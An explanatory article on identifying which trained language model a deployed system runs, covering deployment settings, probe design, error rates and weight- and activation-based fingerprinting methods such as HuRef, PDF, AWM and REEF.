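# Identifying a trained AI model across deployment contexts: which properties are stable

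## What does it mean for two deployed systems to run the same model?

Model identification is the task of determining which trained AI model a deployed system runs. It is needed because users rarely handle a model directly. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests to a company's server. The company may have trained the model itself, rented it, or downloaded it for free and altered it. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, describes a deployed language model as usually "a name behind an API" (the interface through which one program sends requests to another). The caller sees neither the model nor how the company runs it.

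Several groups ask whether two systems run "the same model", but they mean different things by it. Developers want to find unlicensed copies of their work. Customers who pay for one model want to know that the seller has not substituted a cheaper one. Regulators want to know that the public is using the model they examined. Attackers want to identify a model so that they can rehearse an attack on a copy of it.

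### From weights to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer. The scores depend on the text so far and on the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A checkpoint is one exact set of weights, saved at one point in training.

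The drawing of tokens has settings of its own. The best known is the temperature $T$, which turns a token's score $z_i$ into its probability $p_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, the same scores give 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. The weights are the same, but the answers occur with different frequencies. At temperature zero the program always takes the top token, but the text can still vary because servers process requests in batches of changing size, which slightly alters the results of the arithmetic. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

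### What deployment adds

A company that deploys a checkpoint has to decide how precisely to store its weights. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and money but shifts the scores a little.

Deployed systems can also differ in the text around the user's message. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the company places before every conversation, for example to discuss only rail tickets. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them too. The user may not see any of this text. Parikh sent the same one-line question to Grok 4.7 and GPT-4o, and was billed for 1,247 input tokens on the first and 12 on the second. The comparison is inexact because models split text into tokens differently, but most of the extra tokens came from one fixed text that somebody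 had placed before the message.

Some companies also put the model inside a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), a program that gives it tools such as a web browser, keeps a memory and calls it repeatedly until a task is done. Whatever the arrangement, customers reach the model through an endpoint, an address to which they send requests under a model's name. Companies selling the same model can set it up quite differently. Parikh tested 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies. Eleven produced step-by-step reasoning before the answer on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls.

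Researchers sort these choices by whether they change the weights. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for detecting copied models, lists fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text), quantization and the merging of several models as choices that change the weights, and system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval as choices that don't. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, makes the same distinction. It counts pruning, which deletes weights, as a change to the model, but not scaffolding.

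### Five senses of "the same model"

Pacchiardi and colleagues find no objective answer to how much a model can be altered before it becomes a different model. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. One can still specify what has to stay the same, and five candidates are in use.

Two systems run the same checkpoint if their weights are identical. Anyone with both files can check this by comparing their hashes, short strings that change if any bit of the file changes. Labels are less reliable than hashes. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) records for each model both the tag the software used to fetch it and the digest, a hash of what the tag pointed to, and warns that the tag can later point to something else. For one of the five models compared, the researchers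 collected answers in April but didn't look up the digest until the end of July, so the digest could not establish which weights had produced the answers.

Lineage is a looser relation. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, and with them its behaviour. A source model and all its derivatives form one lineage. A merged model has two parents and belongs to both their lineages. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", is harder to classify. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers may sound just like the teacher, but it inherits none of the teacher's parameters, so on a strict reading of the definition it falls outside the lineage.

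Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLIPS* that regulators should identify the instance, which is the exact weights together with their numerical precision, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Some experimenters already count systems in a similar way. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models handle numbers written in different forms, lists the 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen3.5-9B as two systems, although both come from one checkpoint.

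The whole system includes everything else that shapes a response, such as retrieved documents, tools, memory and the scaffold. If a chatbot keeps notes on a user's preferences, the system has changed by the next conversation, but Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that the model has not, because the notes only alter its input.

Most customers have only the name to tell them which model they are using. Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model named. One exception was labeled as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. The number of names can also differ from the number of models for innocent reasons. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models on particle-physics software, covers 42 deployments but only 41 distinct model versions.

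### One model in five deployments

An invented example helps distinguish the senses of "the same model". A developer publishes the weights of a model called Tern-9B and runs an endpoint for it with 16-bit weights, no system prompt, temperature 1 and no tools. Five other companies download the weights. One serves the model with the same settings as the developer. Another quantizes it to 4 bits and keeps the name. A legal software firm fine-tunes it on contracts and sells the result as "Clause". A rail company leaves the weights unchanged, writes a system prompt and calls its assistant "Milo". The last company builds a research agent, advertises it as running on Tern-9B, keeps the developer's settings and puts the agent's instructions in the user message.

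| Deployment | Same checkpoint | Same lineage | Same instance | Same whole system | Same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantized to 4 bits | No (a rounded copy) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on contracts | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| New system prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Placed in an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes (no, if the scaffold adds a system prompt) | No | Yes |

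Only lineage stays the same across all five. The name doesn't reliably identify the weights, since the quantized copy keeps the name even though quantization changed its weights, and "Milo" has the exact weights under another name.

European law does not match any of the columns. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises guidelines under which a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that this threshold applies only to outside companies, and that later training by the original developer, including fine-tuning, never produces a new model. A fine-tune using half of Tern-9B's original training computation would therefore produce a new model if the legal software firm did it, but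 not if Tern's developer did. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues explore a different standard, the size of the change in behaviour, and the answer then depends on what one measures. Two models that each answer eight of ten equally hard questions correctly are equal in capability, but if they miss entirely different questions, one is right and the other wrong on four of the ten. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the choice between such measures as normative and leave the threshold to policymakers.

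### Two requirements on an identifying property

An outside examiner uses behaviour as evidence of which model is running. A fingerprint is a property that arises from training without anyone planting it and that can be used to recognise the model. A planted mark is a behaviour or signal that the owner deliberately trained into the model so that it could be recognised later. To find either, the examiner usually sends probes, which are inputs chosen because the responses help to tell models apart.

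Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, state two requirements on a good probe. Responses should differ between models, so the examiner looks for the probe $q$ that maximises the expected distance between the outputs of two different models $v$ and $v'$:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[d\big(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q),\, \mathrm{LLM}_{v'}(q)\big)\right]$$

Responses should also stay alike within one model when its surroundings change. Here $s$ and $s'$ are two configurations, that is, combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding framework, and the examiner minimises the distance between them:

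$$q^* = \arg\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[d\big(s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)),\, s'(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q))\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of models in one formula and over pairs of configurations in the other, and $d$ is any measure of how different two outputs are.

A property can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose an examiner tests two models, A and B, first with no system prompt and then with an instruction to talk like a ship's captain. For each of three probes, the examiner measures the share of runs in which a certain response appears, and uses the difference between two shares as the distance.

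| Probe and response counted | A, plain | A, captain | B, plain | B, captain | Average gap between models | Average gap within a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 2 + 2?": "4" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Begin a story.": opens with "Once" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Name a bird.": "heron" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The sum gives the same result for both models, so it cannot tell them apart. The story opening separates the models best when both have the same system prompt, but an examiner who does not know the prompt and finds a share of 0.85 cannot tell plain A from B as a captain. The bird separates the models slightly less well, but its result barely changes with the prompt, so it is the one to use.

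The averages also depend on which configurations they include. A probe that is stable across sixty system prompts may still fail on another, so the results support a claim of stability only for the configurations tested.

### Access, candidates and error rates

An examiner with white-box access can inspect a system's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, whereas one with black-box access can only send queries and read the responses. Some services also return token probabilities, which give the examiner more information, but still keep the weights hidden. A regulator may be able to demand more access than a customer can. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a power to request access to general-purpose models through APIs "or other technical means, including source code".

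Methods also differ in which answers they allow. In closed-set identification, the examiner picks the best match from a list of known models. Guessing among the 94 models on Parikh's list would succeed 1.1% of the time, which is the baseline for judging any accuracy figure on that list. The examiner always ends up naming a model, even when the true one is not on the list. Parikh left four endpoints unscored because they were advertised as serving Qwen3.5 122B, which was not on the list, so any match would have been wrong. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these". It is harder because the examiner must decide how poor a match has to be before rejecting it, without having seen the models to be rejected.

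Two rates describe a test that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a suspect model derives from Tern-9B. The true positive rate is the share of derivatives that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that it flags. If a test flags 90 of 100 derivatives and 10 of 1,000 unrelated models, the rates are 90% and 1%. Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. In a public collection with 20 derivatives among 10,000 unrelated models, the same test would flag about 18 derivatives and 100 unrelated models.

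Most tests produce a score, and raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but can miss more true ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random true match scores higher than a random non-match, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose two derivatives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unrelated models score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The derivative scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

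A method can have a good AUC and still perform poorly when false accusations have to be rare. Shao and colleagues compared TRAP, which searches for a prompt that forces a chosen answer out of the source model, with Model Equality Testing, which statistically compares two samples of responses. TRAP had the higher AUC, 0.712 against 0.654. But at a 1% false positive rate, TRAP found 22.7% of the derivatives, while Model Equality Testing found 35.6%. The comparison at 1% matters more to an owner who is about to accuse someone.

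### Tracing an origin and checking an instance

An owner tracing copies of a model wants to know whether a suspect system's model comes from the same lineage. The suspect controls the system's configuration and can write a new system prompt with no real effort. Quantizing or lightly fine-tuning a stolen model also takes very little effort compared with training one. A test that any of these changes could defeat would be useless to the owner, who needs a property that differs between lineages but stays the same within each.

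A regulator who has examined a system needs to know whether the public is getting the same system with the same settings. Richardeau and colleagues collect evidence that the settings matter: system prompts can make a model safer or more harmful, quantization can increase its biases, and changing the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 can move benchmark scores by as much as 10%. For this purpose, the story opening is the better probe. Its four shares, 0.90, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, are all at least 0.10 apart, so a hundred responses would usually be enough to tell which model is running and under which prompt. The bird's shares for model A, 0.80 and 0.75, are so close that a regulator with a hundred responses would pick the wrong prompt more than a quarter of the time.

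The same result can therefore be a success for one examiner and a failure for the other. Richardeau and colleagues ran LLMmap on abliterated models, whose weights have been edited to disable their learned refusals of harmful requests, and it generally identified them as the originals. That would satisfy an owner, since the edited copy is derived from the owner's model, but it would lead a regulator to approve a model with its refusals disabled as if it were the one already examined.

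Whether a test result counts as an error depends on the claim being tested. Parikh cites an experiment in which a provider served the right weights with an added prompt, and two statistical tests rejected the provider in 67% and 53% of cases. The experimenters scored these as false rejections, which is correct if the claim is about the weights. If the claim is that users get the instance that somebody examined, the rejections were correct and the errors were the cases the tests accepted.

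## Do the weights still identify a model after it has been modified?

An owner who suspects that somebody has copied their model can sometimes download the weights of the suspected copy. Matching hashes would prove an exact copy, but even a few minutes of fine-tuning change the hash completely, so the owner has to compare the weights themselves.

### Where training leaves the weights

Training from scratch starts with random weights. A program measures the model's errors on a batch of text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats this many thousands of times. Many settings of the weights work about equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on the random start and the order of the text, so two teams using the same design and data could end up with weights that look unrelated. Fine-tuning starts from a model whose errors are already small, so its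 corrections are also small, and it makes far fewer of them.

*HuRef* (2023), which proposes a fingerprint computed from weights, compares models' weights using cosine similarity. This measure treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and compares the directions of two such vectors. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Ten derivatives of Meta's LLaMA-7B scored between 0.995 and 0.999 against the original. Four independently trained models of the same size scored between 0.003 and 0.015, with the highest score going to LLaMA-2, also from Meta. At a similarity of 0.999, the change from fine-tuning is a vector only about 4% as long as the original.

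In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow to explain which part of the weights fine-tuning changes least. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure how much. Fine-tuning mostly changes the directions with small singular values. It barely changes those with large singular values, which carry most of what the model learned in its original training.

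The HuRef researchers also tried to force the weights away from their starting point. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty on its similarity to the original, and its average score on eight standard benchmarks soon fell to chance. They concluded that a model can hardly move far from its base and keep its abilities. That may only hold for short fine-tuning, since enough training can take a working model far from its base. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on several hundred billion more tokens, and Wang and colleagues measured its cosine similarity to Llama 2 at only 0.505.

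### Why comparing number by number fails

A copyist can also change the weights without any training. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

$$y = 4\max(0,\,2x) + 1\max(0,\,-3x)$$

Suppose a network has two ReLU units and no biases. The first unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 4, and the second has −3 and 1. Listing the incoming weights first gives (2, −3, 4, 1). If somebody swaps the two units and keeps each one's connections, the list becomes (−3, 2, 1, 4). Both versions give the same output for every input, such as 8 for $x = 1$ and 3 for $x = -1$. But the cosine similarity of the two lists is −0.13, so someone who compared them directly would conclude that they were unrelated. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the layers of a language model have thousands of units.

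Rotation can also change the weights without changing the result. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token draws on the others. The model multiplies the numbers that represent a token by one matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key", and only the product of a query with a key affects the result. Suppose the query weights are (1, 2) and the key weights are (3, 2). Their product is 1×3 + 2×2 = 7. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−2, 3), whose product is 4 + 3 = 7 again. The cosine similarity between the old and new lists of four weights is zero.

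Wang and colleagues reordered the weights of Llama-2-7B without changing its function, and its direct similarity to the original fell to 0.386. Rescaling the weights instead lowered the similarity to 0.597. Neither change requires training data.

### HuRef: combinations that cancel the disguise

HuRef multiplies matrices so that these changes cancel. For example, in the swapped network, multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 2×4 + (−3)×1 = 5, whichever order the units are in.

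Let $E$ hold the embeddings, the rows of numbers with which the model represents tokens at its input. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the two other attention matrices (value and output), and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices of the feed-forward part, which has hidden units like those in the example. The three invariant terms for a layer are:

$$E W_Q W_K^\top E^\top, \qquad E W_V W_O E^\top, \qquad E W_1 W_2 E^\top$$

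Suppose a copyist reorders the embedding coordinates with a permutation matrix $P$ and mixes the query coordinates with any invertible matrix $C$. To keep the model working, the copyist has to undo both changes elsewhere, and the first term becomes:

$$(EP)(P^\top W_Q C)(C^{-1} W_K^\top P)(P^\top E^\top) = E W_Q W_K^\top E^\top$$

Each disguise meets its inverse and disappears. The other two terms work in the same way.

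The choice of tokens for $E$ matters because developers often add tokens to a model's vocabulary, for example to support another language. The *HuRef* procedure splits a large fixed body of text into tokens and keeps a set number of the rarest tokens that occur in it. Later training changes rare tokens least, and using the same number of tokens for every model keeps the terms the same size. The score is the cosine similarity of the terms from a few of the last layers.

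In the paper's test, HuRef matched all 51 derivatives to the right base among 18 models. This was closed-set identification, since the true base was always on the list. The scores still varied. Chinese-LLaMA, which was trained further in a new language, scored 0.936 against LLaMA-7B, and the bilingual model BiLLa scored 0.826. LLaMA-2, which was trained independently, scored 0.032.

The terms also depend on the model's design. In many newer models, several query heads share one key head, so the matrices' dimensions no longer match. Shao and colleagues had to repeat the shared parts before applying HuRef to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

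### PDF: a profile of the layers

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use far less information. Their method, which Shao and colleagues call the parameter distribution fingerprint (PDF), computes the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix. This gives a profile of how widely the weights spread at each layer. Two models match if their profiles rise and fall together, as measured by a correlation coefficient.

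Reordering a set of numbers does not change its standard deviation. Rotation preserves the sum of squares, so the standard deviation hardly changes when the average weight is near zero. But someone copying the model could double the query matrix and halve the key matrix in selected layers, which would change the profile of standard deviations while keeping the products of the two matrices the same. HuRef withstands this change because the factors cancel in those products.

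A profile of a few numbers per layer could also match by accident. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about PDF and proposes a method that keeps much more of the information in the weight matrices.

### AWM: matching the units first

AWM first works out how a copyist might have reordered the model, then undoes it. Zeng and colleagues (three of the five also worked on HuRef) begin by asking which changes a model can absorb without giving different answers. Many current models rescale their internal numbers at every layer and encode word order by rotating queries and keys. These operations rule out most ways of mixing coordinates. The embeddings can undergo reordering, sign flips and multiplication by a constant, and the query and key matrices can undergo certain rotations as well. In the notation used above, a disguised model $B$ relates to its source $A$ by:

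$$E_B \approx c\,E_A P D, \qquad W_B \approx \tfrac{1}{c}\,(PD)^\top W_A R$$

$D$ flips signs, $c$ is the constant, $R$ is a rotation, and $W$ is either the query or the key matrix of a layer. The signs are approximate because later training also moves the weights. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and keep only their embeddings.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every embedding coordinate of $A$ and every coordinate of $B$. Pair the coordinates one to one so that the total similarity, ignoring signs, is as large as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, the same kind of problem as giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.
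3. Read the sign flips from the signs of the matched similarities, and apply the recovered order and signs to the query and key matrices of $A$.
4. Compare the aligned matrices layer by layer, using a measure that ignores rotation, and average the results.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have two coordinates. The first coordinate of $A$ has similarities of 0.02 and −0.98 to the first and second coordinates of $B$, and the second has similarities of 0.97 and 0.01. Pairing the coordinates in their existing order gives a total absolute similarity of 0.03, while swapping them gives 1.95. The algorithm therefore swaps them and records one sign flip for the pair with similarity −0.98.

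The fourth step uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). To measure the similarity of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, CKA compares $XX^\top$ with $YY^\top$, the tables of dot products between each matrix's rows, after subtracting averages. A rotation has no effect on these tables because $(XR)(XR)^\top = XX^\top$. Zeng and colleagues use a version that corrects for the chance similarity that tends to inflate ordinary CKA scores. If the models have different numbers of layers, they solve a second assignment problem to decide which layers to compare. The whole calculation takes under 30 seconds on one NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card.

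### LeaFBench and the static tests

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to compare identification methods on the same models. They started from seven pretrained models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters and gathered 149 instances in 13 categories, counting the unmodified pretrained models as one category. Of these instances, 65 have their own weights, while the other 84 reuse the weights of the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) and differ only at run time. The benchmark pairs each of 13 possible sources with each of the 149 suspects, giving 1,937 pairs. For each pair, a method has to decide whether the suspect derives from the source.

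Shao and colleagues found that static tests, which examine the weights without running the model, did better than every other kind they tried. HuRef reached an AUC of 0.994 and PDF 0.995. At a 1% false positive rate, HuRef identified 94.3% of the derivatives and PDF 99.2%.

| Category | Models | HuRef AUC | PDF AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unmodified | 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instruction tuning | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
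| Other fine-tuning | 18 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Fine-tuning through small added matrices | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Quantization | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Merging | 9 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Distillation | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores for distillation show that the tests recognised the student's starting weights, but the tests cannot identify the teacher. LeaFBench assigns each distilled model to the lineage of those starting weights. For example, it counts DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a derivative of Qwen2.5-14B, although the model learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1.

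For a static test, the benchmark also effectively has only 845 of its 1,937 pairs, because the 84 run-time instances add no new weights. All the unrelated pairs come from seven lineages, which can form only 21 different combinations, so they provide limited evidence of how often a test would mistake an independently developed model for a copy. None of the suspect models had reordered or rotated weights either, so PDF's high score is little evidence that it would detect a copy whose maker was trying to hide it.

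### The TinyLlama exception

Both methods scored a perfect 1.000 with every source except TinyLlama-1.1B, where HuRef scored 0.937 and PDF 0.877. Shao and colleagues don't explain the lower scores, but judging from their figures, each method appears to have missed just one model.

The benchmark includes seven sets of TinyLlama weights. A test that ranks six of them above every unrelated model and the seventh below all of them has an AUC of 6/7, or 0.857. PDF's AUC is only slightly higher. HuRef's is about what one would expect if the seventh ranked in the middle of the unrelated models. Shao and colleagues also report a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 5%. Both methods score 0.927 on it, which is what a test that misses one model in seven would score under the usual rescaling.

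PDF lost accuracy only on fine-tuned suspects, so the model it missed is probably one of TinyLlama's two fine-tuned versions. HuRef also lost some accuracy on merged models, so it may have missed a different model.

Size may explain the miss, since TinyLlama is the smallest of the seven and fine-tuning may shift a small model further. But both methods were perfect on Gemma-2-2B, the next smallest. The missed version may instead have been trained unusually heavily, or its label may be wrong. LeaFBench took its derivatives from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload a model and describe its origin, and a mistaken description would make a correct rejection look like an error. One missed model per method is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, or to conclude that small models are harder to trace.

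### Heavier changes

Zeng and colleagues tested more drastic modifications. They collected 60 derivatives, ten for each of six kinds of change, and 90 pairs of unrelated models. For each kind of change, the table shows how many of the ten derivatives each method detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Change | PDF | HuRef | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
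| Adding images, video or audio | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Pruning | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Long continued pretraining | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Continued pretraining did the most damage to the older methods. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens. HuRef's score for this pair was within the normal range for unrelated models. AWM's score, converted from the standard deviations that Zeng and colleagues report, was about 38 on a scale where identical models get 100, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5. LeaFBench classifies two Qwen2.5-Coder models and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as ordinary fine-tuned models, which may be why HuRef lost accuracy in that category.

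A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with several alternatives, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can convert an existing model to this design by copying its feed-forward matrices to make the experts and then training further. AWM compares only the embeddings and the query and key matrices, which the new model inherits, and leaves out the feed-forward part.

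Pruning deletes some of the coordinates or layers, so the matrices no longer have the same size. AWM still found all ten pruned models. The weakest match was a 1-billion-parameter model cut down from Llama 3 8B, which scored about 3.8 by the same conversion. That is higher than any unrelated pair, but by a small margin compared with Qwen2.5-Coder's, and somewhat heavier pruning might have eliminated that margin.

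The singular values of the weights can also help identify a modified model, because reordering and rotation leave them unchanged. Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, compares the singular values of products such as $W_Q W_K^\top$. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave two pruned descendants of Llama-2-7B scores of 0.89 and 0.90, whereas direct cosine similarity gave zero. It also gave 0.50 to OPT-6.7B, an unrelated model, so the gap between related and unrelated models was not always wide. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the overall shape of the weight spectrum as a compact signature that survives later training.

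AWM's perfect result is based on 90 unrelated pairs, drawn from ten models of about 7 billion parameters and ten of about 13 billion. Even if all the pairs were independent, finding no false matches among 90 would be compatible with an actual false-match rate of around 3%. The scores are more reassuring because unrelated pairs averaged below 0.5, and the highest score among them, 1.5, came from two versions of OpenLLaMA, which share a developer and much of their design.

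The choice of unrelated models may also explain why PDF found only 75% of the derivatives here at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 99.2% on LeaFBench. Zeng and colleagues compared unrelated models only with others of similar size, whereas many of LeaFBench's unrelated pairs combine a small model with a large one. Profiles of similar-sized models are probably more alike, so PDF would need a higher threshold to keep false positives at 1% and would miss more true derivatives.

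### What the weights leave out

All these tests need the weights, and a company that sells access through an endpoint normally keeps them private. The *HuRef* paper proposes a test that doesn't require publishing them. The developer computes the invariant terms privately, uses an image generator to turn them into a picture of a dog, and publishes the picture. Related models produce similar pictures. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, shows that the picture came from the weights the developer has committed to. But the test requires the developer of the suspect model to take part, and a developer who has copied someone else's work has little reason to agree.

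Even when the weights are available, matching a derivative to its base model does not show how the derivative behaves. LeaFBench includes versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that were abliterated, or modified to suppress refusals. HuRef and PDF still ranked these versions, like every other derivative of the two models, as more similar to their base model than any unrelated model was.

The configuration plays no part in the calculation, so the rail company's assistant "Milo" would get the same score with any system prompt.

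## Do a model's internal representations stay recognisable?

The rail company's system prompt changes Tern-9B's activations but not its weights. For each token, every layer produces a list of activations, typically a few thousand, that represents the text so far, and passes it to the next layer. The weights exist before the model receives any input, but the activations are computed from that input, so the same question produces different activations after a different system prompt.

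To compare two models' activations, an examiner therefore has to give both models the same inputs. White-box access makes this easy, because the examiner can run both sets of weights directly and leave out the rail company's prompt. Matching up the models' units is harder, because the fifth unit in one has no particular connection to the fifth unit in the other, and the models may have different numbers of units.

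### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which AWM applies to weight matrices, avoids having to match units. For activations, each model gets a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Call these matrices $X$ and $Y$, and let $m$ be the number of inputs. CKA again compares the tables $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$, which now record how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs:

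$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)}{(m-1)^2}$$

Here $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts averages, and HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) is large when the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both models.

Suppose three models read the same three inputs. Model A has one unit, with activations −1, 0 and 1. Model B has two units, with activations (−3, −4), (0, 0) and (3, 4). Model C has one unit, with activations −1, 1 and 0. All the averages are already zero, so $H$ changes nothing, and the tables are:

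$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = 25\,K_A, \qquad K_C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables. It is 4 for A with itself, 100 for A with B, and 2,500 for B with itself, so the CKA of A and B is $100/\sqrt{4 \times 2500} = 1$. This is a perfect match, although B has an extra unit and larger numbers. The trace is 1 for A with C and 4 for C with itself, so the CKA of A and C is $1/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.25$.

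### REEF

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, used CKA to test whether one model was derived from another. They ran a source model and a suspect model on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and compared their activations at layer 18. With Llama-2-7B as the source, CKA averaged 0.997 for its derivatives and 0.222 for unrelated models.

Activations stayed similar even after training that changed the weights a great deal. The mathematics model Llemma scored 0.996 against Llama-2-7B on REEF, but 0.226 on HuRef's invariant terms. Pruned models with much shorter lists of activations also scored above 0.92 on REEF. Reordering the units cannot affect the REEF score, for the same reason that B's extra unit didn't matter in the example.

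REEF may also detect a model's teachers, which comparing weights cannot do. FuseLLM-7B has almost the same weights as Llama-2-7B, but its developers also trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its similarity scores against those two models were 0.67 and 0.62, whereas Zhang and colleagues found only a low similarity between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA. Their results for a second model of this kind, FuseChat-7B, are harder to use because its three scores match those of three pruned Llama models in the same table to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

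### Results on LeaFBench

REEF did worse than HuRef and PDF on LeaFBench, with an AUC of 0.896. It found 63% of the derivatives at a 1% false positive rate.

Shao and colleagues also tested a fingerprint based on gradients. A gradient gives the direction and relative size of the change that a training step on a given input would make to each weight. Their method is an improved version of TensorGuard, which adds random noise inside the model, computes the resulting gradients and summarises them with statistics such as their mean and standard deviation. Two models match if their summaries are close. The method had an AUC of 0.798 and found 37% of the derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its AUC was 0.411, which is worse than guessing.

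| Category | REEF AUC | Gradient AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unmodified | 0.987 | 0.882 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.991 | 0.888 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.986 | 0.772 |
| Quantization | 0.851 | 0.749 |
| Merging | 0.936 | 0.818 |
| Distillation | 0.843 | 0.886 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that the shared inputs may be responsible. Two unrelated models might produce similar activations simply because they read the same sentences, which would make false matches more common. They did not test this, but their figures allow a partial check.

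With Llama-2-7B as the source, REEF's AUC was only 0.750, which means its true positive rate averaged 75% over all false positive rates. Its partial AUC was 0.872, which gives the same 75% average over false positive rates up to 5% once the usual rescaling is undone. Loosening the threshold can never lower the true positive rate, so the two averages can only match if the rate is 75% throughout. Three quarters of the derivatives must therefore have scored above every unrelated model, and the other quarter below all of them.

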